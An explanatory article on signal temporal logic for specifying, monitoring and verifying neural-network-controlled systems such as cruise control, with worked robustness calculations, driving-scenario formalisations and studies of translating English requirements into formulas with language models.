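# Signal temporal logic for explaining and verifying neural network controllers and monitors

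## What signal temporal logic is and what it is asked to do

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. An engineer can use it to write that the gap to the car ahead never falls below 5 metres, or that whenever the gap falls below 5 metres, it reaches 10 metres again within 2 seconds. A computer can check a recording of the gap against the formula and return true or false, along with a number for the margin by which the recording passed or failed. STL was first used to test electronic circuits. Engineers now also use it for cars, robots and other machines in which software, sometimes a neural network, acts on the physical world.

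### A controller and a monitor

In adaptive cruise control, a sensor measures the gap to the car ahead and the speed of both cars several times a second. A controller turns those measurements into a command to brake or accelerate, and the car's response changes the gap that the sensor measures next. The physical system under control, here the car on its road, is called the plant. The plant and controller act on each other, forming a closed loop. The values of the gap over time are a signal, and one finite recording of them is a trace. Suppose the controller is a neural network, a large array of numbers called weights that a training procedure has adjusted until the network's outputs scored well.

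Anyone with the network's file can read its weights, which fix the command it outputs for any set of measurements. But the weights alone don't determine how the car behaves. Whether the gap recovers within 2 seconds also depends on the brakes, the load, the road surface and the driver ahead, and on how each command changes the network's next input. At ten measurements a second, two seconds of driving means twenty passes through the network, with some physics after each. Put the same weights into a loaded van and the gap traces will differ. Even a single pass is hard to follow. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), lists lack of interpretability among the well-known weaknesses of learned robot controllers, along with poor performance in unfamiliar settings and vulnerability to adversarial inputs.

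STL avoids the problem because it doesn't require looking inside the network. In *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, Maler and Ničković describe the usual arrangement, in which engineers observe only the system's inputs and outputs, and a monitor checks each behaviour against the specification. They acknowledge that monitoring can catch faults but cannot establish that none remain. The monitor is often a small program that software generates from the formula, as the library in *MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) does. It can also be a second neural network, which adds another learned system that could be wrong. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) trains such a network to predict a formula's verdict before the recording is complete.

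### Verification, validation and explanation

People give formulas three jobs, and success at one of them says little about the others.

Verification means establishing that a system meets its specification, which is given as a fixed formula. Full verification covers every behaviour the system can produce. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) distinguishes this from a lighter version, in which a monitor checks one or more individual behaviours without regard to whether they cover everything the system could do. Falsification, a deliberate search for a behaviour that violates the formula, is also a lighter form. Manganaris and colleagues note that it is good at finding bugs but offers no guarantee when it finds none.

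Validation puts the formula itself on trial. Does it capture what people want? Suppose someone proves that the cruise controller always keeps a gap of at least 5 metres. At 30 metres a second the car covers 5 metres in a sixth of a second, so the proof stands and the car is still dangerous. No amount of computation on the formula and the controller would reveal the mistake, because the mistake lies between the formula and the intention behind it. (The word has a looser use in the literature. Maler and Ničković call simulation-based testing "validation", and so do many engineers.)

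Explanation instead starts from behaviour that a system has already shown and looks for a formula that describes it. Donzé and Maler saw this use in biology, where researchers had no specification to enforce. They wanted a compact model of what a network of chemical reactions does, in the form of the tightest formula that agreed with their observations. Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012), in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, call this the inverse problem and hope for a "succinct and human intelligible description" of the data. They place such a formula between a detailed dynamical model that reproduces every fluctuation in the recording and a vague summary of the form "A causes B". The formula must agree with what the system does, a property called fidelity, and a person must be able to interpret it correctly.

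These jobs are easy to confuse because one formula can do all of them. In *Video2STL*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) present this as an advantage, because the same formula in their robot-training system serves as a requirement to read, a monitor to run and a source of reward during learning. Manganaris and colleagues, in a single sentence, describe formal methods as a way to give neural controllers interpretability, behavioural guarantees and safety assurances. The guarantees depend on the formula's exact meaning, while interpretability depends on readers understanding that meaning, and only experiments on people can show whether they do.

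### From programs to signals

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 to reason about computer programs. An LTL formula describes a sequence of states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The sequence gives the order of the states but not the time between them, so "eventually the door opens" is true however long the door takes to open. Donzé and Maler identify three features of LTL that suit programs but suit physical systems poorly: time is a succession of steps, states take discrete values, and the answer is always yes or no. STL as people use it now drops all three features.

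Metric temporal logic (MTL) added explicit timing by attaching a time interval to each operator, so a formula can require the door to open within 10 seconds. Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) does the same but rules out intervals that consist of a single instant. Both build formulas from yes-or-no facts, such as whether the door is open. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced STL by replacing those facts with numerical inequalities. The overview *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists two differences from LTL: STL applies to continuous signals, and it allows explicit time limits.

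The original motive was practical. Designers of analog circuits lacked the automated checking that designers of digital chips had, and simulation was slow: according to Maler and Ničković, simulating a few nanoseconds of a complex circuit often takes hours or even days. They give a typical requirement from that world. A voltage-like signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger switches on, x must drop below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. In STL this takes one line:

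`G( |x| < 6 ∧ ( ↑trigger → F[0,600] G[0,300] ( |x| < 1 ) ) )`

Here ↑ marks the moment the trigger switches on. The other symbols need a proper introduction.

### The grammar and what makes a formula true

The smallest formula is a predicate, an inequality over signal values. Its standard form is f(x) ≥ 0, where f is any function that turns the current measurements into a number, so "gap ≥ 5" is the predicate gap − 5 ≥ 0. Larger formulas grow out of predicates by a short grammar, in which φ and ψ stand for any formula already built:

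`φ ::= f(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ ∨ ψ | G[a,b] φ | F[a,b] φ | φ U[a,b] ψ`

The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". G is "always" (from "globally"), F is "eventually" (from "finally") and U is "until"; many authors write □ for G and ◇ for F. The numbers a and b are time bounds, and they count from the moment at which someone evaluates the formula, which need not be the start of the recording. Truth is therefore always truth at a time t:

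- f(x) ≥ 0 holds at t if the inequality is true of the measurements at t. "Not", "and" and "or" work as in ordinary logic.
- G[a,b] φ holds at t if φ holds at every time from t + a to t + b.
- F[a,b] φ holds at t if φ holds at some time from t + a to t + b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ holds at t if ψ holds at some time t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ holds at all times from t until t′.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at time 0. The operators F and G are redundant in the grammar, since F[a,b] φ means the same as "true U[a,b] φ", and G[a,b] φ the same as ¬F[a,b] ¬φ. Definitions of "until" also differ on whether φ U[a,b] ψ requires φ to hold at the moment of evaluation. Donzé and Maler require it, whereas Maler and Ničković do not, so different tools can give different verdicts on the same formula at that boundary.

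Suppose a sensor samples the gap once a second from t = 0 to t = 5 and records 12, 9, 6, 4, 7 and 11 metres. The floor rule, G[0,5] (gap ≥ 5), is false on this trace because the gap is 4 at t = 3. The formula F[0,5] (gap < 5) is true for the same reason. The "until" formula (gap ≥ 5) U[0,4] (gap ≥ 10) is false at t = 1 because the gap falls to 4 before it next reaches 10, at t = 5. The same formula is true at t = 0 because the gap is already 12.

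Conditional requirements use an arrow. "If A then B", written A → B, abbreviates ¬A ∨ B: either A does not occur or B holds. The cruise-control requirement about recovering becomes

`G[0,3] ( gap < 5 → F[0,2] ( gap ≥ 10 ) )`

or, in words, at each time from 0 to 3 seconds, if the gap is below 5 metres then it reaches 10 metres within 2 seconds. Call this the recovery rule. Engineers use the shape constantly. Thomsen and colleagues give a version in which a temperature above 100 degrees must return below 90 within 5 minutes. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, describe the pattern as a timed causal relation between two signals, which is generous. The formula checks that one thing follows another in time. The recovery rule comes out true whether the controller braked or the car ahead simply sped off, and a person who reads the formula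 as an explanation of what the controller does could easily supply a cause that the formula never mentions.

A formula's time horizon, which Thomsen and colleagues call temporal depth, is the length of recording needed to judge it. A predicate needs only the present moment, so its horizon is 0. "Not" leaves the horizon unchanged, "and" and "or" take the longer horizon of their two parts, and a temporal operator with bounds [a,b] adds b to the longest horizon beneath it. Nested bounds therefore add up, and Deshmukh and colleagues compute the stretch of signal that each part of a formula needs by working down through the formula and adding the intervals. The recovery rule has horizon 3 + 2 = 5 seconds, exactly the length of the trace. If its outer bound were [0,5], judging it would take a recording up to t = 7. Thomsen and colleagues point out that if an operator has no upper bound, a monitor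 that waits for the whole horizon would never reach a verdict, and they suggest choosing a large finite bound. Even with finite bounds, a monitor on a moving car that waits for the whole horizon gives a delayed verdict on every formula that looks ahead.

### Formulas with blanks

Parametric STL, from Asarin and colleagues, lets the person writing a formula leave thresholds and time bounds, such as "5 metres" or "2 seconds", as unknowns and fill them in from data. The formula's validity domain is the set of all parameter values that make it true of a given trace.

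If the floor rule for the gap trace becomes G[0,5] (gap ≥ p), the trace satisfies it for every p up to 4 and for none above, so p = 4 gives the tightest and most informative formula. With two unknowns there is usually no single best answer. An example is the rule "for t in [0,3], whenever the gap is below 5 it reaches q metres within s seconds". The gap is below 5 only at t = 3, when it is 4 metres, and it grows to 7 metres one second later and 11 metres two seconds later. The trace therefore satisfies the rule with q = 4 and s = 0, q = 7 and s = 1, or q = 11 and s = 2, and none of these pairs is tighter than another in both q and s. Asarin and colleagues search for the whole boundary of such trade-offs. Their search relies on each unknown having a fixed polarity, meaning that raising it always makes the formula easier to satisfy (as with s) or always harder (as with q).

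Exact calculation slows down quickly as recordings get longer. For a stabilisation formula with three unknowns, Asarin and colleagues needed 84 seconds on a recording of just 16 samples, and the answer contained 37,709 inequalities. With 32 samples, the program reached its ten-minute limit. An approximate search, which tests well-chosen points and uses polarity to rule out whole regions, could handle all 1,024 samples.

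They also notice a trade-off in fitting formulas to data that matters for explanation. The tightest formula is only just true, so with p = 4, a reading one centimetre lower would make it false. A looser formula tolerates more noise but describes the behaviour less precisely.

### Robustness

"Room to spare" has an exact definition. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) motivates it with two signals that satisfy the same rule, which is that if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. One signal swings well past both limits, while the other only just reaches them and fails if a little bounded noise is added. A true-or-false verdict doesn't distinguish between these signals. It also treats a gap of 4.99 metres and a collision as the same violation of the floor rule.

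The remedy is to compute a number, the robustness, that is positive for satisfaction and negative for violation. Fainekos and Pappas defined it for MTL. Donzé and Maler restated it for STL and showed how small the step from ordinary truth is. Write true as +1 and false as −1. Then "and" is already the smaller of two numbers, "or" the larger, and "not" a change of sign. Robustness keeps those rules and merely stops rounding the predicates to ±1. With ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t:

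- ρ(f(x) ≥ 0, t) = f(x(t))
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) )
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) = max( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) )
- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) = the maximum, over t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t up to but not including t′

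The robustness of a formula is its value at the worst moment for "always" and at the best moment for "eventually". In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a robot must stay within range of a wifi router, and the robustness of its path depends only on the point furthest from the router. Other definitions exist, but *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this min/max version as the most common in testing and monitoring. Because it ignores everything except one extreme moment, it causes problems when a search algorithm uses the robustness value as a guide.

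### The gap trace worked through

The values of gap − 5 for the floor rule, G[0,5] (gap ≥ 5), are 7, 4, 1, −1, 2 and 6. "Always" takes the minimum, so the robustness is −1. The trace violates the rule, and the smallest gap is 1 metre below the required 5.

The inner part of the recovery rule, "gap < 5 → F[0,2] (gap ≥ 10)", means "not (gap < 5), or F[0,2] (gap ≥ 10)". The table gives the value of each piece at each second. The last two rows stop at t = 3 because the outer "always" ends there.

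| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap (metres) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| gap < 5, value 5 − gap | −7 | −4 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −6 |
| not (gap < 5), value gap − 5 | 7 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| gap ≥ 10, value gap − 10 | 2 | −1 | −4 | −6 | −3 | 1 |
| F[0,2] (gap ≥ 10), maximum over this second and the next two | max(2, −1, −4) = 2 | max(−1, −4, −6) = −1 | max(−4, −6, −3) = −3 | max(−6, −3, 1) = 1 | | |
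| whole condition, larger of "not (gap < 5)" and the row above | max(7, 2) = 7 | max(4, −1) = 4 | max(1, −3) = 1 | max(−1, 1) = 1 | | |

"Always" over [0,3] takes the minimum of 7, 4, 1 and 1, which gives +1. The trace satisfies the recovery rule.

Two different moments produce that 1. At t = 3, the gap was below 5 metres, and it recovered to 11 metres, 1 more than the required 10. At t = 2, the gap was 6 metres, 1 above the threshold, so the rule did not require a recovery. If the gap had been slightly more than a metre smaller, the rule would have been violated, because the gap did not reach 10 metres by t = 4. A person who sees only "+1" cannot tell whether it reflects the successful recovery at t = 3 or how close the rule came to being triggered at t = 2.

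### What the sign and the size guarantee

Fainekos and Pappas prove that a formula is satisfied if its robustness is positive and violated if its robustness is negative. If the robustness is zero, the formula could be either true or false. For example, when the gap is exactly 5 metres, "gap ≥ 5" is true and its negation is false, yet both have robustness 0 because negation only changes the sign. Deshmukh and colleagues count zero as satisfaction by convention, while *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* treats it as inconclusive, which is the safer reading.

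The size of the robustness value is a margin of error. As Donzé and Maler state the result, if a trace has robustness r, any other trace gets the same verdict as long as the value of every predicate function differs from the original by less than |r| at every moment. On the gap trace, every reading can be off by less than 1 metre, in any combination, and the recovery rule will still be true and the floor rule false.

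The condition applies to the predicate's value, which only sometimes equals the measurement. Writing the floor rule as 100 × gap − 500 ≥ 0 multiplies its robustness by a hundred without making anyone safer. If a two-second following distance, gap − 2 × speed ≥ 0, has robustness 1, the verdict stays the same despite a gap error of just under 1 metre if the speed is exact, or a speed error of just under half a metre per second if the gap is exact, but not necessarily both together. Fainekos and Pappas avoid the scaling problem by defining each predicate's value as the distance from the current state to the boundary of the region where the predicate holds, so that the margin is a distance between signals.

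Even then the number can understate the true margin, though it never overstates it. Their example is a signal that stays at 0, under the rule that it must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two regions cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 in either direction. The computed robustness is only 1, because the calculation for "or" measures the margin within each region separately, not within their union. They prove that the number is exact for a satisfied formula that uses only "and" and "always", with any "not" applied directly to predicates. The recovery rule lies outside that class, but its +1 happens to be exact too, because lowering the last reading from 11 to just under 10 makes the rule false.

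The guarantee does not cover delays. If the gap stays at 7 metres for one more second and reaches 11 at t = 6 instead of t = 5, the robustness of the recovery rule drops from +1 to −1. This happens because the original recovery arrived exactly on its deadline, which the +1 does not reflect. Donzé and Maler make the same point with three signals of equal robustness, one of which almost misses its deadline. They define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes.

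Robustness also depends on what the signal is assumed to do between samples. Deshmukh and colleagues hold each reading constant until the next one arrives, so the recovery rule keeps its robustness of +1 in continuous time. Donzé and Maler compute robustness for piecewise-linear signals. If straight lines join the gap readings, the gap falls below 5 metres at t = 2.5, which starts the two-second clock half a second earlier, and it doesn't reach 10 metres until t = 4.75. The rule is then false, with robustness −1/3, although the readings are the same. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which a result from sampled data also holds for the continuous signal. One is that the signal must not move further between samples than the robustness allows. This example fails that condition, because the gap changes by 2 metres between t = 2 and t = 3 and by 4 metres between t = 4 and t = 5, while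 the robustness is only 1.

The last limit matters most for a controller. The margin covers changes to a recording, but in a closed loop a change at one moment also alters what follows. If the sensor misreads the gap by half a metre at t = 1, the network issues a different command, the car brakes later, and by t = 3 the true gap may be off by much more than half a metre. Fainekos and Pappas state that a bound δ is needed on how far the system's signals can drift when its starting state or disturbances vary. If the robustness of one trace exceeds δ, every trace within that drift gets the same verdict. Finding a usable δ is hard with a neural network in the loop, and a single recording does not supply one, however large its robustness.

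## Writing a safety requirement as a formula

The calculations so far start from a finished formula. Writing one means choosing measurable quantities, thresholds and time limits that express a safety concern about a machine. Any of these choices can be wrong even when the formula is precise.

### From a hazard to a draft

For the cruise controller, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Name the hazard: the car hits the one ahead.
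2. Choose signals that the system measures. The gap and the two speeds are available. Road friction matters too, but if no sensor measures it, the formula has to assume a fixed, pessimistic value.
3. Form the predicates. "Too close" could mean gap < 5, or a gap smaller than some distance that grows with speed.
4. Choose the temporal pattern. "Never too close" counts every cut-in by another driver as a failure of the controller. "Never too close for longer than 2 seconds" doesn't.
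5. Set the thresholds and time bounds, using physics, regulations or recordings of good driving.
6. Test the draft on example traces, including some that ought to fail.

For step 4, engineers can draw on catalogues of specification patterns, which are ready-made temporal shapes with blanks for the details. *Real-Time Specification Patterns and Tools* (2013) extends the original catalogue, by Dwyer, and *Consistency of Property Specification Patterns with Boolean and Constrained Numerical Signals* (2017) describes how such a catalogue works. Some patterns require an event to occur or never to occur, others fix the order of events, and each combines with a scope, meaning the part of the run it applies to. The combinations give 55 types. Four patterns come up often in safety work:

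| Pattern | Example | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter a region | `G[0,60] ¬( 2 ≤ x ≤ 4 ∧ 1 ≤ y ≤ 3 )` | For the next 60 seconds, the robot stays out of the rectangle. |
| Respond within a deadline | `G[0,60] ( obstacle < 3 → F[0,1] ( brake ≥ 0.5 ) )` | Whenever an obstacle is nearer than 3 metres, the brake is at least half on at some moment in the following second. |
| Recover within a deadline | `G[0,60] ( gap < 5 → F[0,2] G[0,3] ( gap ≥ 10 ) )` | Whenever the gap is below 5 metres, it gets back to 10 within 2 seconds and then stays there for 3. |
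| Avoid one thing until another holds | `( door ≥ 1 ) U[0,30] ( key ≥ 1 )` | The robot keeps at least 1 metre from the door until it has the key, which it gets within 30 seconds. |

The recovery example is stricter than the recovery rule in the previous section, which would hold even if the gap reached 10 metres for only one reading. The door example also requires the robot to find the key, which is easy to miss. If the robot may finish without the key as long as it stays away from the door, the formula needs "or `G[0,30] ( door ≥ 1 )`" at the end.

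### The ISO 34502 driving scenarios

ISO 34502 is an international standard for testing automated cars against critical scenarios, which are foreseeable situations where the car should avoid a collision or at least limit the harm. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) expresses 24 of the standard's motorway scenarios in STL. There is one for each combination of road type (main road, merge zone or departure zone), action by the car under test (keeping its lane or changing it) and danger from another car (cutting in, cutting out, coming up too fast behind or driving too slowly in front).

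These formulas describe dangerous situations, so a verdict of "true" means the situation occurred. Engineers can use them to find such situations in driving logs or to generate tests for a controller. A requirement on the controller would need a further part, such as "if this scenario occurs, no collision follows".

Scenario 1 is a cut-in on the main road while the car under test keeps its lane. With most of the arguments left out, the formula is

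`initSafe ∧ mainRoad ∧ ( laneKeep U danger ) ∧ cutIn`

where

`cutIn = ¬sameLane ∧ F ( danger ∧ F[0,minDanger] ( sameLane ∧ aheadOf(SV, POV) ) )`

SV is the car under test, POV is the other car, and operators without bounds extend over the rest of the recording. The formula matches recordings in which the two cars start at a safe distance on the main road, with POV in a different lane, and SV keeps its lane until danger arises. At some moment the cars are dangerously close, and within minDanger seconds of that moment POV is in SV's lane and ahead of it. The inner "eventually" links the danger to the lane change. Without it, the formula would also match a harmless cut-in followed by unrelated danger a minute later.

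Almost everything depends on the meaning of "danger". Reimann and colleagues use the distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published model of safe driving. It is the smallest gap at which the rear car can still avoid a crash if the front car brakes as hard as it can:

`d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)`

or zero if that comes out negative. The first three terms add up the distance the rear car covers while its driver reacts for ρ = 0.6 seconds, in the worst case still accelerating at a = 5 m/s², and then brakes at b_min = 6 m/s². The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while braking at b_max = 8 m/s². With both cars at 30 metres a second, this gives 18 + 0.9 + 90.75 − 56.25 = 53.4 metres, more than ten times the 5-metre floor in the cruise-control example. Reimann and colleagues chose the value of b_min so that the result would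 roughly match a German rule of thumb, which sets the safe distance in metres at half the speed in kilometres per hour. A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance. The cars violate the RSS distance only when they are too close in both directions, since otherwise every car passing in the next lane would count. "Danger" is a violation that lasts for minDanger seconds.

The readable names can be misleading. `aheadOf(SV, POV)` is true when the front of SV is behind the rear of POV, so it means that POV is ahead of SV, although the name suggests the opposite.

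### Finding the gap between formula and intent

Early drafts of the formulas lacked initSafe, which requires a short danger-free period at the start. Without it, most of the formulas were true for the wrong reason on some recordings. An "until" formula is true at once if its second part already holds, as on the gap trace. A recording that began with the cars too close therefore satisfied "POV drives faster than SV until danger arises", however slowly POV was driving.

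STL Debugger, a browser-based tool that some of the same researchers had built, revealed another gap. The tool computes the truth value and robustness of a formula and each of its parts for a given signal. It can also construct a signal that satisfies a given formula. For an early definition of danger, which was much looser than the RSS one, it produced a signal in which the two cars were too far apart to affect each other. The definition was not meant to include such cases. A person still had to recognize that the example was wrong, but that is easier than spotting the fault in the formula.

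The tool can also compare two drafts of a formula. A user can ask it for a signal that satisfies "old formula and not new formula", and any signal it returns is a case in which the revision changes the result.

Reimann and colleagues then ran seven main-road formulas on highD, a collection of car movements recorded by drones above German motorways. A filter formula picked out 32,398 recordings of car pairs in which danger arose after a safe start. Formulas that followed the standard's wording matched 74.2% of them. Much of the shortfall arose because the standard describes "acceleration" and "deceleration" as differences in speed between the cars, so a slower car speeding up from behind didn't count. When the formulas allowed for actual acceleration and braking, the share rose to 93.5%, and looser rules about the cars' positions raised it to 96.1%.

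These figures show that the scenarios cover nearly everything the filter classifies as dangerous, but not that the filter is right. The reported precision of 100% follows from the definitions, because every scenario formula includes the filter's condition for danger. The number of dangerous cut-ins found in highD depends heavily on how danger is defined. Earlier researchers had found 144 when danger meant less than 4 seconds to collision, and 7,219 when it meant following less than 2 seconds behind. Reimann and colleagues found 4,091 with their stricter formula and 9,364 with the extended one, which also counts cars that pull in behind.

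### Small errors with large effects

Swapping "always" and "eventually" changes a requirement completely. Suppose the gap should settle at 10 metres or more. `F[0,3] G[0,2] (gap ≥ 10)` expresses this: at some point in the first 3 seconds, a 2-second stretch begins in which the gap never drops below 10. The swapped version, `G[0,3] F[0,2] (gap ≥ 10)`, requires only that from each moment in the first 3 seconds, a gap of 10 is at most 2 seconds away. Two short traces, with one reading a second, get opposite verdicts:

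| Gap from t = 0 to t = 5 | `F[0,3] G[0,2] (gap ≥ 10)` | `G[0,3] F[0,2] (gap ≥ 10)` |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 8, 11, 8, 11, 8 | false (−2) | true (+1) |
| 8, 8, 8, 11, 11, 11 | true (+1) | false (−2) |

The swapped formula accepts a car that surges back and forth and rejects one that settles.

Time bounds are easy to get wrong by one. An interval from 0 to 2 seconds covers three readings if they are taken once a second. On the gap trace from the previous section (12, 9, 6, 4, 7, 11), the recovery rule `G[0,3] ( gap < 5 → F[0,2] ( gap ≥ 10 ) )` is true. If an engineer allows two readings instead of three and writes F[0,1], the rule becomes false, because the gap is only 7 metres at t = 4. Someone will probably notice that false alarm, but an error in the outer bound is worse because it can hide a real failure. G[0,2] leaves out t = 3, the first moment at which the gap is below 5. If the car never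 recovers and the readings are 12, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, the correct rule gives a robustness of −1, but the shortened rule gives +1, the same value as for the successful recovery.

That pass is a case of vacuous satisfaction, meaning that the formula is true but the part that matters was never tested. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel, 2010) gives the standard example of a system that meets the rule "every request gets an acknowledgement" by never issuing a request. The correct recovery rule can also pass vacuously. A gap that stays at 40 metres satisfies it with a robustness of +35, far above the +1 of the car that got into trouble and recovered. Keeping 40 metres may be excellent driving, but it provides no evidence about whether the car would recover from a smaller gap.

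*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) gives an algorithm for checking each if-then part of a formula. The algorithm computes the interval during which the "if" can affect the verdict, then checks whether the "if" stayed false throughout that interval. For the recovery rule, it checks `G[0,3] ¬( gap < 5 )`. A trace that satisfies this formula does not test recovery. The same check works on the runs of a trained policy.

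Some formulas are true of every possible trace. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise a requirement that a car's speed v should exceed 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One participant with a background in formal logic wrote

`F[0,30] ( v > 100 → G[0,20] ( v > 100 ) )`

A parked car satisfies this formula. Whenever the speed is 100 or less, the "if" part is false, which makes the if-then statement true, and "eventually" needs only one such moment. If the speed instead stays above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, it does so for the first 20, so the formula is true in that case too. The correct formula is `F[0,30] G[0,20] ( v > 100 )`. Software from the same researchers catches the mistake before anyone records a trace. It checks whether a formula is always true or always false, whether it contains redundant parts,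 and whether some part never affects the result. A formula with the wrong number, such as 5 instead of 50, would still pass all three checks.

### From English to STL

The people who know what a machine must not do often can't write STL, so researchers have tried to translate ordinary language into it. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022) presents DialogueSTL, a system for a robot in a small grid world. The system split a sentence into phrases, matched them to 15 known predicates, and listed candidate formulas. It then prompted the user for missing details, such as the order of tasks or a time limit, and used one or two demonstrations to choose among the candidates. A simple program, given the right answers, took the user's place. The system found exactly the intended formula in 71% to 100%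 of cases, depending on the sentence.

An output can match the reference formula exactly and still fail to express the requirement. For "turn on the lamp before picking up the purple cube", the usual output, which counted as correct, was `F[0,10] ( lampOn U[0,8] cubePickedUp )`. Under the definition of "until" given earlier, a robot that picks up the cube within 10 seconds with the lamp off satisfies this formula. The avoid-until pattern would have captured the order, because it forbids picking up the cube until the lamp is on.

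Large language models have since replaced the phrase matching. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, September 2026) reports that the strongest models tested get about 89% of requirements right in one attempt, and argues that better models alone won't close the gap because people leave things out of what they write. In its framework, a language model writes a formula, and a separate component turns the formula back into English without seeing the original request. The user compares this restatement with what they meant and either accepts it or explains what is wrong, for up to ten rounds. In one example, the request was that a blind "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes". The model wrote F[0,300], the restatement read "closed at some point within the next 300 seconds", and after one correction the model wrote G[0,300].

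The test set held 500 requirements written by experts. They covered driver assistance, drones, smart homes and automated warehouse-style vehicles, plus a group with nested time conditions. Of the 500, 335 were complete, 122 came with a known mistranslation, and 43 lacked information needed to write a formula. An automated judge built from language models acted as the user in the large test, and people did so in a smaller study of 40 requirements per model.

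| Model | Correct in one attempt | Automated judge accepted | Human user accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 97.5% |

Ye and Yin call the automated-judge column "closed-loop accuracy", but it counts the formulas the judge accepted, some of which are wrong. Few are wrong when the judge is good. Experts reviewed 634 accepted formulas and found 629 correct. But when the researchers made the judge wrongly accept 10% of the time, acceptance for Qwen2.5-7B rose to 92.0% while its true accuracy fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. A tired engineer who clicks "accept" too readily could have the same effect. Accuracy also depends on how specific the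 corrections are. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-Max reached 99.5% true accuracy with specific corrections and 89.9% when told only to try again.

Five errors in 634 is a low rate for a single formula. But if errors are independent, a machine with 100 requirements has about a 55% chance of having at least one accepted formula that is wrong.

Translation scores also don't measure whether the requirement itself is right. In the large test, the simulated user works from a requirement that an expert has written or completed, but real users may not know which threshold they need, or may never have thought of the hazard. A perfect translator would turn "always keep at least 5 metres" into the floor rule, and the restatement would match the request word for word, even if 5 metres were the wrong threshold.

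Video2STL, by Atasever and colleagues, takes the numbers in a formula from robot data instead of asking a person for them. A vision-language model is given a video of a task and writes formulas with blanks for the thresholds and time bounds, using a fixed list of predicates such as "near", "grasped" and "at goal". If the video shows something important that the list lacks, the model must report the missing concept instead of inventing a predicate. Video2STL then fills in the blanks using 70% of the successful robot runs and tests whether the finished formulas hold on the remaining 30%. A person reviewing a formula can trace its structure to the video and its numbers to the robot runs.

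The test on held-out runs can reject a formula that is too strict but never one that is too loose, because loosening a threshold only makes it easier for successful runs to pass. In a task where the robot had to stand a peg upright and let go, the fitted formula counted the peg as upright at up to 15.9° of tilt, although the peg tips over at 11.8°. The trained robot got the peg upright at some point in 59% of attempts, but the peg was still upright at the end in only 5%. Atasever and colleagues trace this failure to the threshold. A formula for a walking robot used the predicate "periodic leg motion", which was on the approved list but had no definition in terms of the robot's signals, so they had to drop it.

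### What STL cannot express

Some requirements are hard to express in STL even when every signal is available. Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli (2026), in *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification*, merge two lists of requirements from the car and aerospace industries into ten classes. Limits on values, relations between signals and timed responses suit STL well. The other six classes concern a signal's shape, such as spikes, overshoot and oscillation. To describe an oscillation in STL, an engineer has to constrain the signal at many moments, and the resulting formula is specific to one waveform. Mandrioli and colleagues propose extending STL with predicates on frequencies, so that an oscillation can be specified as a peak at one frequency. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) reports the same difficulty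 with shapes and lists other extensions for spatial requirements.

Plain STL also can't store a value for later comparison. For example, it can't express "the gap returns to what it was when braking began", because that requires the earlier reading. Reimann and colleagues had this problem with "the lane the car started in", which they had to supply as an external input. A separate component can record the old value and pass it on as an extra signal.

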